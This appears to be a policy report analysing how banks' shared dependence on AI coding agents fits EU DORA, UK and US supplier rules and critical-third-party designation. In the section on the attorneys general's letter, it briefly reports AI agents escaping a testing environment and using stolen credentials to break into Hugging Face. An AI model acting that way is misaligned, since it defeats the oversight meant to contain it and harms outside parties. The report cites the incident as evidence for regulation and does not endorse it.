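The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes how an outage of one or several key models could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments, but only if customer-facing functions had come to rely heavily on those models. This scenario concerns run-time dependence, so it applies much more to a bank whose payment service calls a model for each transaction than to one whose developers use a coding agent. The Bank mentions code generation as a way to improve productivity. It also considers common weaknesses in widely used models, but its main example is many firms misjudging risk and mispricing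 loans.

By July 2026 the Bank of England had set out three scenarios. It judged that in all of them firms would have to correct software flaws faster and more often, which would lead to more errors and a greater risk of disruption. In the most favourable scenario, defenders stay ahead of attackers and the effect on banks' finances is limited. Even then, relying on a handful of AI providers to find and fix flaws could create a new form of concentration risk. In the middle scenario, a failure or a precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts several firms at once.

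The worst scenario comes closest to the danger from coding agents. In it, attackers exploit the same or similar weaknesses at several firms or suppliers, some firms install fixes before testing them properly, and disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement. But the Bank attributes this to a growing backlog of known flaws, including those in widely used third-party software, and does not suggest that a shared coding agent introduced them. Elsewhere in the report, it lists coding support among the "lower-risk operational tasks" for which trading firms use more autonomous AI.

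According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), its General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March. In a formal warning adopted on 25 June and published in July, the ESRB called the most advanced AI models a source of systemic risk and listed dependence on a few AI providers among the reasons. It also noted that those providers depend on cloud companies. Its main concern throughout is attackers.

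The accompanying ESRB note is more cautious about how likely a crisis is. It illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios but states that they imply no particular likelihood. It acknowledges that most past cyber incidents in finance were local and did not impair the wider system. The board judges that attackers have the advantage for now, but expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers in the long term.

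The European Central Bank (ECB) also focuses on attacks. Its *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) warns in the overview that the possibility of severe and widespread disruption from cyberattacks is growing rapidly as AI improves. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), published in the ECB's review two years earlier, discusses suppliers more directly. It says one firm's AI problem can become systemic when many firms use AI for many tasks and buy it from few suppliers. It mentions help with coding as one possible use, and concedes that any discussion of AI's systemic consequences is "largely based on conjecture".

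That was a fair description in 2024. The evidence on AI-assisted attacks is much stronger now, and authorities are still under pressure to respond. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported on 3 December that authorities faced calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on large technology companies' poor patching. The evidence that a shared coding agent could cause a financial crisis has grown much less. A supervisor who cites the ESRB's "severe" rating as proof of that danger would be overstating the evidence.

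### The case for expecting little damage

A sceptic could argue from past outages that a shared failure would do limited damage. CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of machines in a morning and AWS's failure affected banks on two continents, but neither caused a financial crisis. UK banks have an IT failure every few days, and customers complain, use another card or try again later. On this view, an outage of a coding agent should matter even less, because it leaves live services running.

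Operational failures also differ from the losses that usually cause banks to fail. A bank that can't send payments for a day still owns its loans and bonds. The central bank can lend to it and keep payment systems open later, and regulators can give firms more time to meet deadlines. VoxEU also distinguishes between a costly IT failure and a systemic crisis.

A coding flaw would do systemic damage only if four conditions held together. The flaw would have to affect a critical service, the affected firms would have to handle much of the market, something would have to trigger the flaw at those firms at about the same time, and the repair would have to take longer than the firms' tolerances for disruption allow and longer than any emergency help could last. If each condition had a one-in-five chance and they were independent, about one flaw in 625 would meet all four. Banks' code differs, and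 release checks would catch many flaws before release. The same AI models are also finding old flaws in software that banks already share, which could prevent more joint failures than coding agents cause.

This argument makes a persuasive case against treating an agent outage as a systemic threat, and it gives good reason to doubt that a typical coding mistake would spread beyond one bank. But the comparison with CrowdStrike and AWS is less reassuring about flaws that corrupt records, because in both incidents firms quickly learned what was wrong and their data was mostly intact. If a bank's records were corrupted, central bank lending could cover a shortage of cash, but the bank would still have to work out which of its balances were correct.

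The one-in-625 figure is also right only if the conditions are independent. Suppose many large banks use the same agent to implement a new payment-message standard, and the agent misreads a rule that applies only on the last business day of the year. The same flaw would then be in a critical service at all of those banks and would cause errors on the same day. The first three conditions would be met together, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the banks could correct the code and their records.

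## Applying the rules that bind each firm

The law already requires banks to test changes, keep track of suppliers and plan to work without them, and these preparations partly determine how quickly a bank can correct a flaw. Most of these rules predate coding agents, so each firm has to work out how general duties apply to an agent. Under DORA, a firm has to determine whether the agent is a service the regulation covers and whether it supports a function important enough to trigger stricter duties.

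### Whether the agent is an ICT service

DORA's rules on suppliers apply to information and communication technology (ICT) services, which the regulation defines as digital and data services that users receive through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A coding agent on subscription easily fits, because the supplier's computers answer the bank's requests every day under a continuing contract. It makes no difference that the service is AI. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* includes a summary of lawyer Josefine Spengler's account of supervisory practice, in which authorities treat AI as an ICT system under existing rules, particularly DORA.

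The rules on suppliers may not apply if a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers with free client software, because nobody is providing an ongoing service. DORA's rules for the bank's own systems would still require it to catch the model's mistakes. When a developer uses a personal subscription, there is a supplier, but the bank has no contract with it to register. DORA requires firms to limit access to their systems to approved activities, so the bank should either ban such subscriptions or replace them with a company contract.

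### Whether it supports a critical or important function

Every ICT service brings some duties, and a service that supports a critical or important function brings more.

| | Every ICT service | Extra duties for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Enter the contract in the register of information | Tell the supervisor about the planned contract |
| Before signing | Assess the risks and the supplier's suitability | Consider how hard the supplier is to replace, and any subcontracting |
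| Contract | Service levels, data locations, help with incidents, termination rights | Precise performance targets, notice of material developments, full audit rights, a transition period |
| Leaving | Be able to end the contract in listed circumstances | Keep a documented and tested exit plan |

DORA defines a critical or important function but not what counts as supporting one. The definition covers more than stoppages. A function also qualifies if its "defective" performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial law. An agent that writes payment code can make payments defective, so a bank can't rule out, in the register or elsewhere, that the agent supports a critical or important function just because payments continue without it.

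The broad reading can go too far, because code editors, compilers and search engines also influence payment software, and a bank that classified them all as critical would learn little about its real dependencies. The regulation's text doesn't settle which duties apply, but a better test is how much the bank relies on the agent. A bank that needs 30 hours to repair a card fault by hand, as in the earlier example, can't stay within its 24-hour limit without the agent, so it should apply the stricter duties. A bank that could repair the fault by hand in 12 hours, and whose staff check the agent's code thoroughly, can reasonably argue for the lighter ones.

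### From the register to the exit plan

Suppose a bank decides that its coding agent supports payments. It tells its supervisor about the planned contract and prepares a register entry. The templates for the entry come from an EU implementing regulation of November 2024, which the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) lists among DORA's supporting rules. Before signing, the bank also has to consider whether the contract would add to its ICT concentration risk.

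DORA's definition of concentration risk covers exposure to "critical" providers, meaning those that the European authorities have designated. They designated 19 in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but had not added any specialist AI developer by early December 2026. Read literally, the definition covers a bank's exposure if it buys Claude through AWS but not if it buys the same model from Anthropic.

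Article 29 can help here because its two tests don't depend on designation. The firm must consider whether the supplier is hard to replace, and whether the firm would end up with several contracts with the same supplier or "closely connected" ones. The bank should therefore apply both tests wherever it buys the model. Two startups that rent the same model may not count as closely connected, since DORA doesn't define the phrase and it may refer only to ties of ownership or control. But for a bank worried about a shared flaw, the common model matters more than who owns the startups.

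The contract needs precise performance targets, and the supplier must give notice of developments that could materially affect its ability to meet them. If a coding agent's supplier promises only that the service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can replace the model with one that writes worse code without missing a target or having to notify the bank. A bank that wants notice of a new model version, system prompt or default permission should write that requirement into the contract.

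If the bank buys from a startup that rents its model, the contract must state whether the startup may subcontract and on what conditions. The bank also has to assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service. If the supplier is outside the EU, the bank must consider whether it could enforce its rights there.

The bank and its supervisor must have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, although the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights. An audit can show who can publish an update and how the supplier tests it, but it can't list the mistakes the model will make in payment code. The bank would still learn more from an audit than from the assurances and contracts that most firms in the Bank of England's survey rely on.

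Finally, the bank needs a plan for leaving the provider without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its services to clients. The plan must identify alternatives, and the bank must test it sufficiently and review it periodically. DORA's exit rules cover moving the service and the bank's data elsewhere, but they don't require the bank to find or recheck code the agent has already written.

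### Testing and approving software changes

DORA's rules on software changes are clearer because they are the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. Under Article 9, a firm must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to its ICT systems in a controlled way. This applies to changes of any size, whether or not the system is critical.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) also requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. It lets firms assess and approve emergency changes after they go live. These rules suit a bank like Citi, whose agents hand their work to a developer and can't release it themselves.

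The firm must also test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year, using testers who are independent of the work. Suitable tests include source code reviews, where feasible, and end-to-end tests. Central securities depositories, which record who owns securities, and clearing houses must also look for vulnerabilities before every deployment. A clearing house that releases ten changes a day with an agent's help must therefore do this ten times a day.

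Independence in these rules concerns people and departments. A bank would probably satisfy the wording if one team wrote code with a model and a separate team tested it with the same model. The experiments on correlated errors suggest that the second team might then miss the same rare inputs as the first.

### Three uses of the same agent

A bank can use one agent, under one contract, for work that DORA treats very differently.

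| Use | Does the agent support a critical or important function? | What is clear | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an internal report tool | Usually not | The basic supplier duties and the rules on changes apply | Very little |
| Changing a payment engine under human review | Arguable | The bank must test and approve every change | Whether the stricter supplier duties apply |
| Repairing live systems with its own permissions | Yes, if those systems support such a function | All the stricter supplier duties apply | Whether the agent can release a repair that no person has approved |

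The report tool is easy to classify if it produces, say, a weekly summary of staff holidays. If it calculates figures that the bank sends to its regulator, an error could put the bank in breach of the law, and the tool may support a critical or important function. The bank should therefore classify the tool by how people use its reports.

The payment engine, the program that processes the bank's payments, is the hardest to classify. Human review is good evidence that the bank controls the changes, but it doesn't show that the bank could manage without the agent. If reviewers approve hundreds of changes a week that they could not have written in that time, the bank depends on the agent. Most banks that use agents on their payment systems would be wise to apply the stricter duties, because a contract that lacks audit rights and a transition period is hard to renegotiate after something has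 gone wrong.

An agent that repairs live systems by itself creates run-time dependence, so a bank can hardly argue that the service would keep running without it. Approval is difficult because, if the agent diagnoses the fault, writes the correction and releases it, the same system has requested, implemented and approved the change. The bank could approve a short list of actions in advance, such as restarting a server or restoring the previous version of a program. It could also treat an urgent repair as an emergency change and have a person approve it afterwards, though using the emergency route every day would be hard to defend.

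Some banks may want a second AI system to approve the agent's repairs. The rules require independent functions but don't explicitly require a person to perform them, so a bank could argue that this arrangement complies. That argument would be weak if both systems ran on the same model.

The three uses can also merge over time. A bank may buy an agent for internal tools and find a year later that developers are using it on payments. DORA requires firms to review their map of functions and dependencies at least yearly, which is slow for a tool whose permissions a developer can change in a minute. Separate permissions for each system would help keep the original classification accurate.

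### How the UK and US rules differ

UK firms have to consider whether using the agent counts as outsourcing. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, treats an arrangement as outsourcing if a supplier performs work that the firm would otherwise do itself. Writing software fits that description, but a bank can argue that its own developers still do the work and the agent is a tool the bank has bought. The PRA's 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing gives off-the-shelf machine learning models as an example of a purchase that may fall outside the definition.

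Whether the use of a coding agent counts as outsourcing affects only some of a firm's duties. For material outsourcing, a firm has to notify the PRA in advance, secure audit rights and prepare an exit plan. The PRA also expects suitable controls over other important supplier arrangements, even if they are not outsourcing. The operational resilience rules apply whatever the contract looks like. A firm has to identify the people, technology and other resources that each important business service needs, and stay within its impact tolerance if they fail. A bank that can't repair its payment system within that tolerance without an agent has a problem under these rules.

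The UK authorities have not announced separate rules for AI agents. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* summarises their plans for 2026, under which AI is a supervisory priority and there will be more discussion with firms, another survey and a report from the AI Consortium.

In the US, the main text on suppliers is the guidance on third-party relationships that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued in June 2023. It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another company, so it applies whether or not using a coding agent counts as outsourcing. It addresses planning, choosing a supplier, the contract, monitoring and termination, and it calls for the most care where the activity is critical. But it doesn't have the force of law, so a US bank can decide that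 it doesn't need a particular audit right, while an EU bank must have one if its agent supports a critical or important function.

American banks are also less sure how far down the supply chain their responsibility extends. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) reports that examiners apply the guidance inconsistently, and that banks want to know the limits of their duty to supervise "Nth-party" suppliers directly. Bank and fintech associations published the document, according to ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026), and suppliers of cloud services and generative AI took part in the discussion behind it. These groups have an interest in narrow limits, but their complaint is fair, because a bank that licenses an agent from a startup needs to know whether examiners expect it to investigate the startup's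 model supplier as well.

### What the American guidance of 2026 leaves out

US agencies also publish guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty or misused calculation, such as a poor estimate of which borrowers will default. They replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model also excludes rule-based software that doesn't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The guidance therefore covers neither the coding agent nor most of the payment code it writes.

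Even for models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC adds that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies the guidance to every institution the FDIC supervises, though the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

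Banks still need controls on their use of agents despite the exclusion. *SR 26-2 lands*, an article from the software vendor Roval AI, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, which tells banks to rely on their own risk management for tools outside its scope. The third-party guidance also still covers the agent's supplier. In April, the agencies also planned to formally ask banks about their use of generative and agentic AI.

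In the autumn the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which OCC (2026) describes as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. It suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that repairs live payment systems needs much stronger controls than one that drafts a reporting tool.

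The framework also covers vendors, testing and resilience, but its controls are illustrative. Its examples of AI use don't include software development, although the list is not exhaustive. The OCC does not require a bank to add up its AI risks, so examiners may see each use of a shared model separately. The framework is guidance only for the OCC's own examiners. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

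In June 2026, regulators were also asking banks directly how they used AI, but were not yet prescribing what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). By October they had increased their efforts to contain the risks, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. However, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a warning from the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat that recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally and could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

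### The attorneys general's appeal to Congress

In a letter dated 23 September 2026, 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, urged Congress to regulate AI immediately. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports their warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", along with critical infrastructure and national security. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this appeal with the federal banking agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance.

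The letter's main evidence comes from outside finance. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The attorneys general argue that developers' incentives make them unlikely to prevent such incidents quickly enough on their own. This is a serious argument about AI developers, but the incident is weak evidence about whether a coding agent would introduce the same mistakes into many banks' payment systems.

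The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists demands from a coalition of attorneys general, including expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, safety leaders who can't be overruled for commercial reasons, and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. The attorneys general also want to keep state AI laws in force and to enforce any federal AI law themselves.

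The most useful demand for banks may be for government-led investigations of incidents, with public findings. If investigators published details of a recurring flaw in agent-written code, every bank could search its own systems for it. Congress had not passed a law requiring such investigations by early December 2026. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but a coding mistake that duplicates payments unnoticed might not count as one.

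### How a compliant firm can still be unprepared

A bank can have a complete set of documents and still not know what it depends on. Suppose it buys "an AI development platform" from a reseller. It registers the reseller, checks its finances and obtains the right to audit its offices, but the contract doesn't name the model. If the model's developer retires a version or changes its terms, the reseller hears first, and the bank may find out only when its agents start to behave differently. The contract should name the model and the cloud that hosts it, and require notice before either changes. The bank should also ask whether its audit rights cover the model's developer, because a reseller can't pass on audit rights it doesn't have.

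An exit plan can have a similar gap. Suppose the bank's main agent comes from one startup and its backup from another, but both run on model X. The plan works if the first startup goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, but fails if model X goes down or its developer's terms exclude one of the bank's offices, as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan concluded that Anthropic's did in Hong Kong. The bank needs either a backup that runs on a different model and has already been tried on the bank's own code, or enough programmers to do the urgent work by hand.

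Many plans probably assume the second option without testing it. A bank could check by recreating an old payment fault in a test environment, switching off every coding agent, and timing its developers as they repair the fault. Leaving on the agents that review and test code would understate the repair time. If the plan assumes 12 hours and the repair takes 30, an audit of the supplier would not have revealed the difference.

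DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, but it doesn't specifically require a test without the coding agent. It names cyberattacks and switches to backup infrastructure as scenarios for larger firms, and a bank could test both every year with its coding agent running throughout.

### Why full compliance leaves shared dependence in place

Suppose ten banks avoid all these mistakes. Each knows which model it uses, audits the supplier and has successfully practised its exit. Each finds that model X writes the best code and that it could move to model Y within a day. Under Article 29, each can reasonably conclude that its supplier is easy to replace. But all ten have code from X in their live systems, and if X went down they would all switch to Y on the same day.

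Nothing in Articles 28 to 30 requires any of these banks to choose a different supplier because the others have chosen X. DORA's definition of concentration risk mentions the financial stability of the whole EU, but a bank can't assess that from its own contracts. The banks report their arrangements to the authorities, who pass combined information to the Oversight Forum, an EU committee. The authorities may therefore see the concentration, but a bank that has met its own duties has no legal reason to reduce it.

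UK and US rules leave the same gap. Each UK bank shows that it can stay within its own impact tolerance, and each US bank manages its own suppliers. Ten auditors could each correctly find that X's developer handles updates well, without considering what one bad update would do to ten banks at once. DORA does allow several firms to arrange a joint penetration test of a shared supplier, in which testers imitate real attackers. The testers might find a way to tamper with the client software, but they wouldn't be looking for a missing reference number in ten banks' payment code.

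Compliance may increase concentration. Audits, detailed reporting and help during incidents cost a supplier money, and a large AI developer can afford them more easily than a startup. If every bank chooses the supplier that best meets the legal requirements, many will choose the same one. No bank has much reason to pick a weaker agent to protect the wider system. The authorities can change this only by placing duties directly on the supplier or by requiring more of the banks.

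## Deciding whether to supervise the supplier directly

The EU and the UK can place duties on a technology supplier after designating it as critical to finance. By early December 2026 they had designated cloud companies, data vendors and payment-software firms, but no specialist AI developer. The US keeps no such list, although its banking agencies can examine some of the work that suppliers do for banks. A supervisor has to ask whether a coding agent's supplier would meet the legal criteria for designation, and whether designating it would make a simultaneous failure at many firms less likely or less harmful.

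### How the EU chooses a supplier

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the securities regulator, ESMA, jointly decide whether to supervise a supplier directly. They begin with the data in firms' registers of information, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assess the suppliers with national authorities, notify those that appear critical and consider any objections before deciding.

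The European Union set four criteria in Article 31 of DORA:

- how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number of firms it serves and their total assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system, and how much they depend on one another
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, either directly or through subcontractors
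- how hard the supplier is to replace

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* turns these criteria into a two-stage test. The first stage is mostly quantitative, and a supplier has to meet all of its thresholds.

| What the authorities measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reach | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, and at least 10% of that category's assets |
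| Important banks | One bank of global systemic importance, three of national or EU importance, or one of the latter with an especially high official score |
| Other important firms | One systemic clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository, or three other systemic non-banks |
| Substitutability | For at least 10% of the firms in one category, either no other supplier has the capacity to take over or moving would be "highly difficult" |

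Every count includes only services that support critical or important functions, so the third criterion has no separate threshold. In the second stage, the authorities use their judgement to assess how badly losing the service would affect firms, whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers, and whether real alternatives exist.

If the authorities provisionally assess a supplier as critical, it has six weeks to respond. Once they designate it, oversight must start within a month, and the supplier must tell its financial customers. The authorities update the list every year.

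A supplier that isn't on the list can apply to join it. According to EIOPA, an application costs €50,000, and the authorities reply within six months, using the same criteria as in their regular assessment. They could therefore turn down an AI developer that wants to be supervised.

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, contains 19 suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into large cloud providers, data centre companies, network providers and financial technology specialists. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the European arms of IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among the 19.

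At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. The officials gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports more cautiously that AI developers could eventually meet the criteria. The officials' expectation carries some weight because they run the process, but it concerned AI developers in general and not coding agents.

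### What the lead overseer can and can't do

The lead overseer for each designated supplier is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the largest share of the supplier's customers, measured by assets. For an AI developer that mainly serves large banks, this would probably be the EBA. The lead overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations.

Some of these powers suit coding agents well. The overseer can make recommendations about how a supplier rolls out patches and updates, its use of subcontractors, and contract terms that could create a single point of failure. It can also demand incident reports and internal policies. It could therefore ask Anthropic for information that no individual bank can get, such as which customers received a faulty version of Claude Code and when.

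A supplier can face a daily penalty for refusing to provide information, submit to an inspection or report on what it has done about a recommendation, but not for declining to follow the recommendation itself. The penalty is up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for at most six months, so the total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. For a supplier with an annual turnover of $36.5 billion, that is up to $1 million a day, or about $182 million in total.

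National authorities can apply more pressure through the supplier's customers. As a last resort, if a supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, the authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. This threat is hard to believe for a cloud provider, because suspending the service could stop the payments the authorities want to protect. It is more credible for a coding agent, because live services would keep running without it, but suspending the agent would not fix flawed code already in those services.

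The process is also slow compared with software updates. The overseer has up to three months after an inspection to adopt its recommendations, and it must first give the supplier 30 days to explain how the recommendations would affect customers outside finance. The supplier then has 60 days to say whether it will comply. By then it may have replaced the model that the inspectors examined. Recommendations about how a supplier tests and releases every model would stay relevant longer than findings about one version.

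### How the UK chooses

In the UK, the Treasury decides whether to designate a supplier for direct supervision, usually on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA or the FCA. By law, it can do so only if a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It has to consider how much essential financial activities depend on those services, and the number and type of firms that use them. The law sets no percentage thresholds, so the Treasury has more room for judgement than the EU authorities.

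Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole process at about six months. If the Treasury sees merit in a recommendation, it writes to the supplier, and the letter starts a three-month period. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* describes discussions with the supplier, the regulators and other organisations before the Treasury weighs the evidence and makes regulations to designate the supplier. The Treasury can also remove a supplier from the regime.

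The three regulators then oversee the supplier together. They can make rules for it, a more direct power than the EU overseer's recommendations. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, published by Compare the Cloud, lists scenario tests, self-assessments and incident reports to regulators and affected firms among the requirements. The regulators can also commission a "skilled person", an outside expert, to review the supplier.

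The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight applies only to the systemic services these companies provide to finance. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the government expects the total to stay small.

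A supplier doesn't have to run a cloud to qualify. The November additions include BlackRock, which provides the investment management platform Aladdin to other financial firms. But those firms use Aladdin while they are managing money, so they depend on it more directly than a bank depends on the tool that helped write its software.

The EU and UK authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. The EU authorities first had to establish that the UK regulators protect confidential information to an equivalent standard. The agreement should help with suppliers on both lists, such as Google Cloud and Bloomberg. If an AI developer were added to both, British and EU officials could compare what it told them about a faulty update.

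### What US agencies can examine

The main US power to supervise suppliers directly comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to perform a service the Act covers, the federal banking agencies can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. The agencies don't need to designate the supplier or show that many banks use it.

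It's less clear that the Act covers a coding agent. The Act lists services typical of banking when it was written, such as sorting cheques and calculating interest, and similar clerical, accounting and statistical work. The agencies have long applied it to companies that process banks' data. A supplier and an agency could disagree about a coding agent on the same grounds as under the UK's outsourcing rules, though the agency would have a better case if the coding agent repaired live systems by itself.

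The Act is also limited to banks and similar deposit-takers, so the agencies can't use it to examine a supplier's work for insurers or securities firms. But because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, US examiners, unlike those from the EU and UK, wouldn't need a foreign government's permission to visit them. DORA's registers give the EU better data on which firms use a supplier.

### Whether a coding-agent supplier would qualify

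A large AI developer could probably pass the EU's tests of reach if the authorities counted every customer. Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are customers, and one bank of global importance is enough to pass one part of the tests. The developer has to meet the 10% threshold in only one category of firm, so that part may also be easier than it looks. In a category with 15 members, such as a small group of clearing houses, two customers would be enough if they also held 10% of the category's assets.

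The authorities count only services that support a critical or important function, and banks can reasonably disagree about whether a coding agent does. Suppose 600 of 1,000 banks use the same agent. If 60 of them record it as supporting a critical function, the supplier's share is 6%, which is too low to meet this part of the test for direct supervision. If 150 do, the share is 15% and the supplier meets it, even though the banks may depend on the agent no more than in the first case.

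Banks also have a reason to choose the lighter classification, which spares them the stricter duties on audits, contracts and exit plans. If most of them do so, the supplier's count stays low. The authorities can use other data alongside the registers, and they should do so for coding agents, because otherwise the supplier's status would depend largely on how its customers had filled in a form.

Some evidence supports the stricter classification. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a March seminar for officials and industry, quotes an official's figure that 38% of the major incidents banks report relate to changes in IT systems. A tool that writes a large share of those changes could affect critical services. But the figure doesn't show how often an agent wrote the faulty change, or whether agents make such incidents more or less common.

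Substitutability is even harder to judge. A bank can often switch coding products or models within days, so few banks would find moving "highly difficult". Members of the AI Consortium working on concentration risk were less optimistic at its June 2026 meeting. According to the Bank of England's minutes, they reported that concentration arises particularly in models and computing capacity, "with limited alternatives". They also confirmed, when asked, that firms rely more on AI that suppliers run for them than on models they host themselves. The questioner had noted that such services may be harder to replace.

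The finding comes from a survey within the members' professional network, so it may not represent the industry. It also covers AI providers of every kind. A bank whose customer-service system depends on one model may need months of testing to replace it, while its programmers could switch to another coding agent almost immediately. The survey is therefore better evidence that AI developers are hard to replace than that their coding tools are.

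The decision also depends heavily on whether firms would have to switch suppliers at the same time. Under the EU test, authorities consider whether another supplier has "the required capacity". A second AI developer could easily take on one bank, but perhaps not fifty at once. The regulation doesn't specify whether authorities should assess one firm switching or many switching together. They have good reason to consider simultaneous moves, because the regime is meant to deal with failures that affect many firms.

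Even when read generously, both regimes leave a gap because they focus on what happens if the supplier stops providing its service. A model that runs without interruption but writes the same omission into fifty payment systems hasn't had an operational failure in the usual sense. The EU's first stage also requires the supplier to be hard to replace, so a supplier whose customers could easily switch would not meet this test, even if its code remained in all of their systems.

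An AI developer is therefore more likely to qualify because of other uses of its models than because of its coding agent. If enough banks run customer service, document processing or fraud checks on Claude, Anthropic could meet the thresholds even if no bank classified its coding agent as critical. The EU's lead overseer would then focus mainly on the services that support critical functions, but DORA lets it extend its assessment to other services where necessary, so it could examine the coding agent too. UK regulators could examine the agent only if it were part of a service within their regime.

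A small company that sells a coding product built on someone else's model would probably fall below the thresholds. The authorities can designate its model supplier instead, because the delegated regulation includes subcontractors in the assessment. But they have to know who that supplier is, and the registers may not show it.

### Whether designating a cloud company covers the models it sells

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are already on both lists, and all three sell AI models or coding tools. Whether the authorities can already supervise a large part of the coding-agent market depends on who made the model and which legal regime applies.

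Under Article 31, the EU authorities must count the services of a supplier's whole corporate group when deciding whether the supplier is critical. Designating the supplier doesn't necessarily place every company in the group under oversight. The overseer supervises the designated supplier, and can look beyond its most critical services only where necessary to address the risks. It would have a good case for examining a coding agent that Google Cloud sells to banks, but a weaker one for examining how another Google company trained the underlying model.

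The overseer's powers are clearer when a cloud company sells another company's model. If a bank uses Claude through AWS, the overseer can ask AWS how it hosts the model, who can change it and what happens in an outage. It can also ask for information about companies that AWS has outsourced operations to. It can't go into Anthropic's offices and ask how the company tested the latest version, because AWS is the designated supplier.

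| How the bank gets its coding agent | Under EU oversight today? | Under UK oversight today? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's own agent | Possibly, if the overseer extends its assessment | Only if it is part of a systemic service in scope |
| Another developer's model, bought through a cloud company | The hosting, but not the model's development | The hosting, if in scope |
| Directly from a specialist AI developer | No | No |

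The same model can receive different degrees of scrutiny depending on how a bank buys it. Fifty banks that use Claude could have identical flaws in their code, whether they buy it from Amazon or Anthropic. Supervising the cloud company covers much of the risk from outages and access to data. But to assess the quality of the code and the effects of a new model version, the supervisor needs access to the company that builds and releases the model.

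### The case for designation

The strongest reason to designate an AI developer is that it has information no bank has. It knows when each version went out and which customers received it, and it may hear from several banks about problems that each bank sees as local. At the June meeting, members of the AI Consortium distinguished supplier outages, which can spread in minutes, from correlated errors that build up gradually. They warned that these errors might become apparent only when someone compares firms. One example would be a reference number missing from many banks' payment code.

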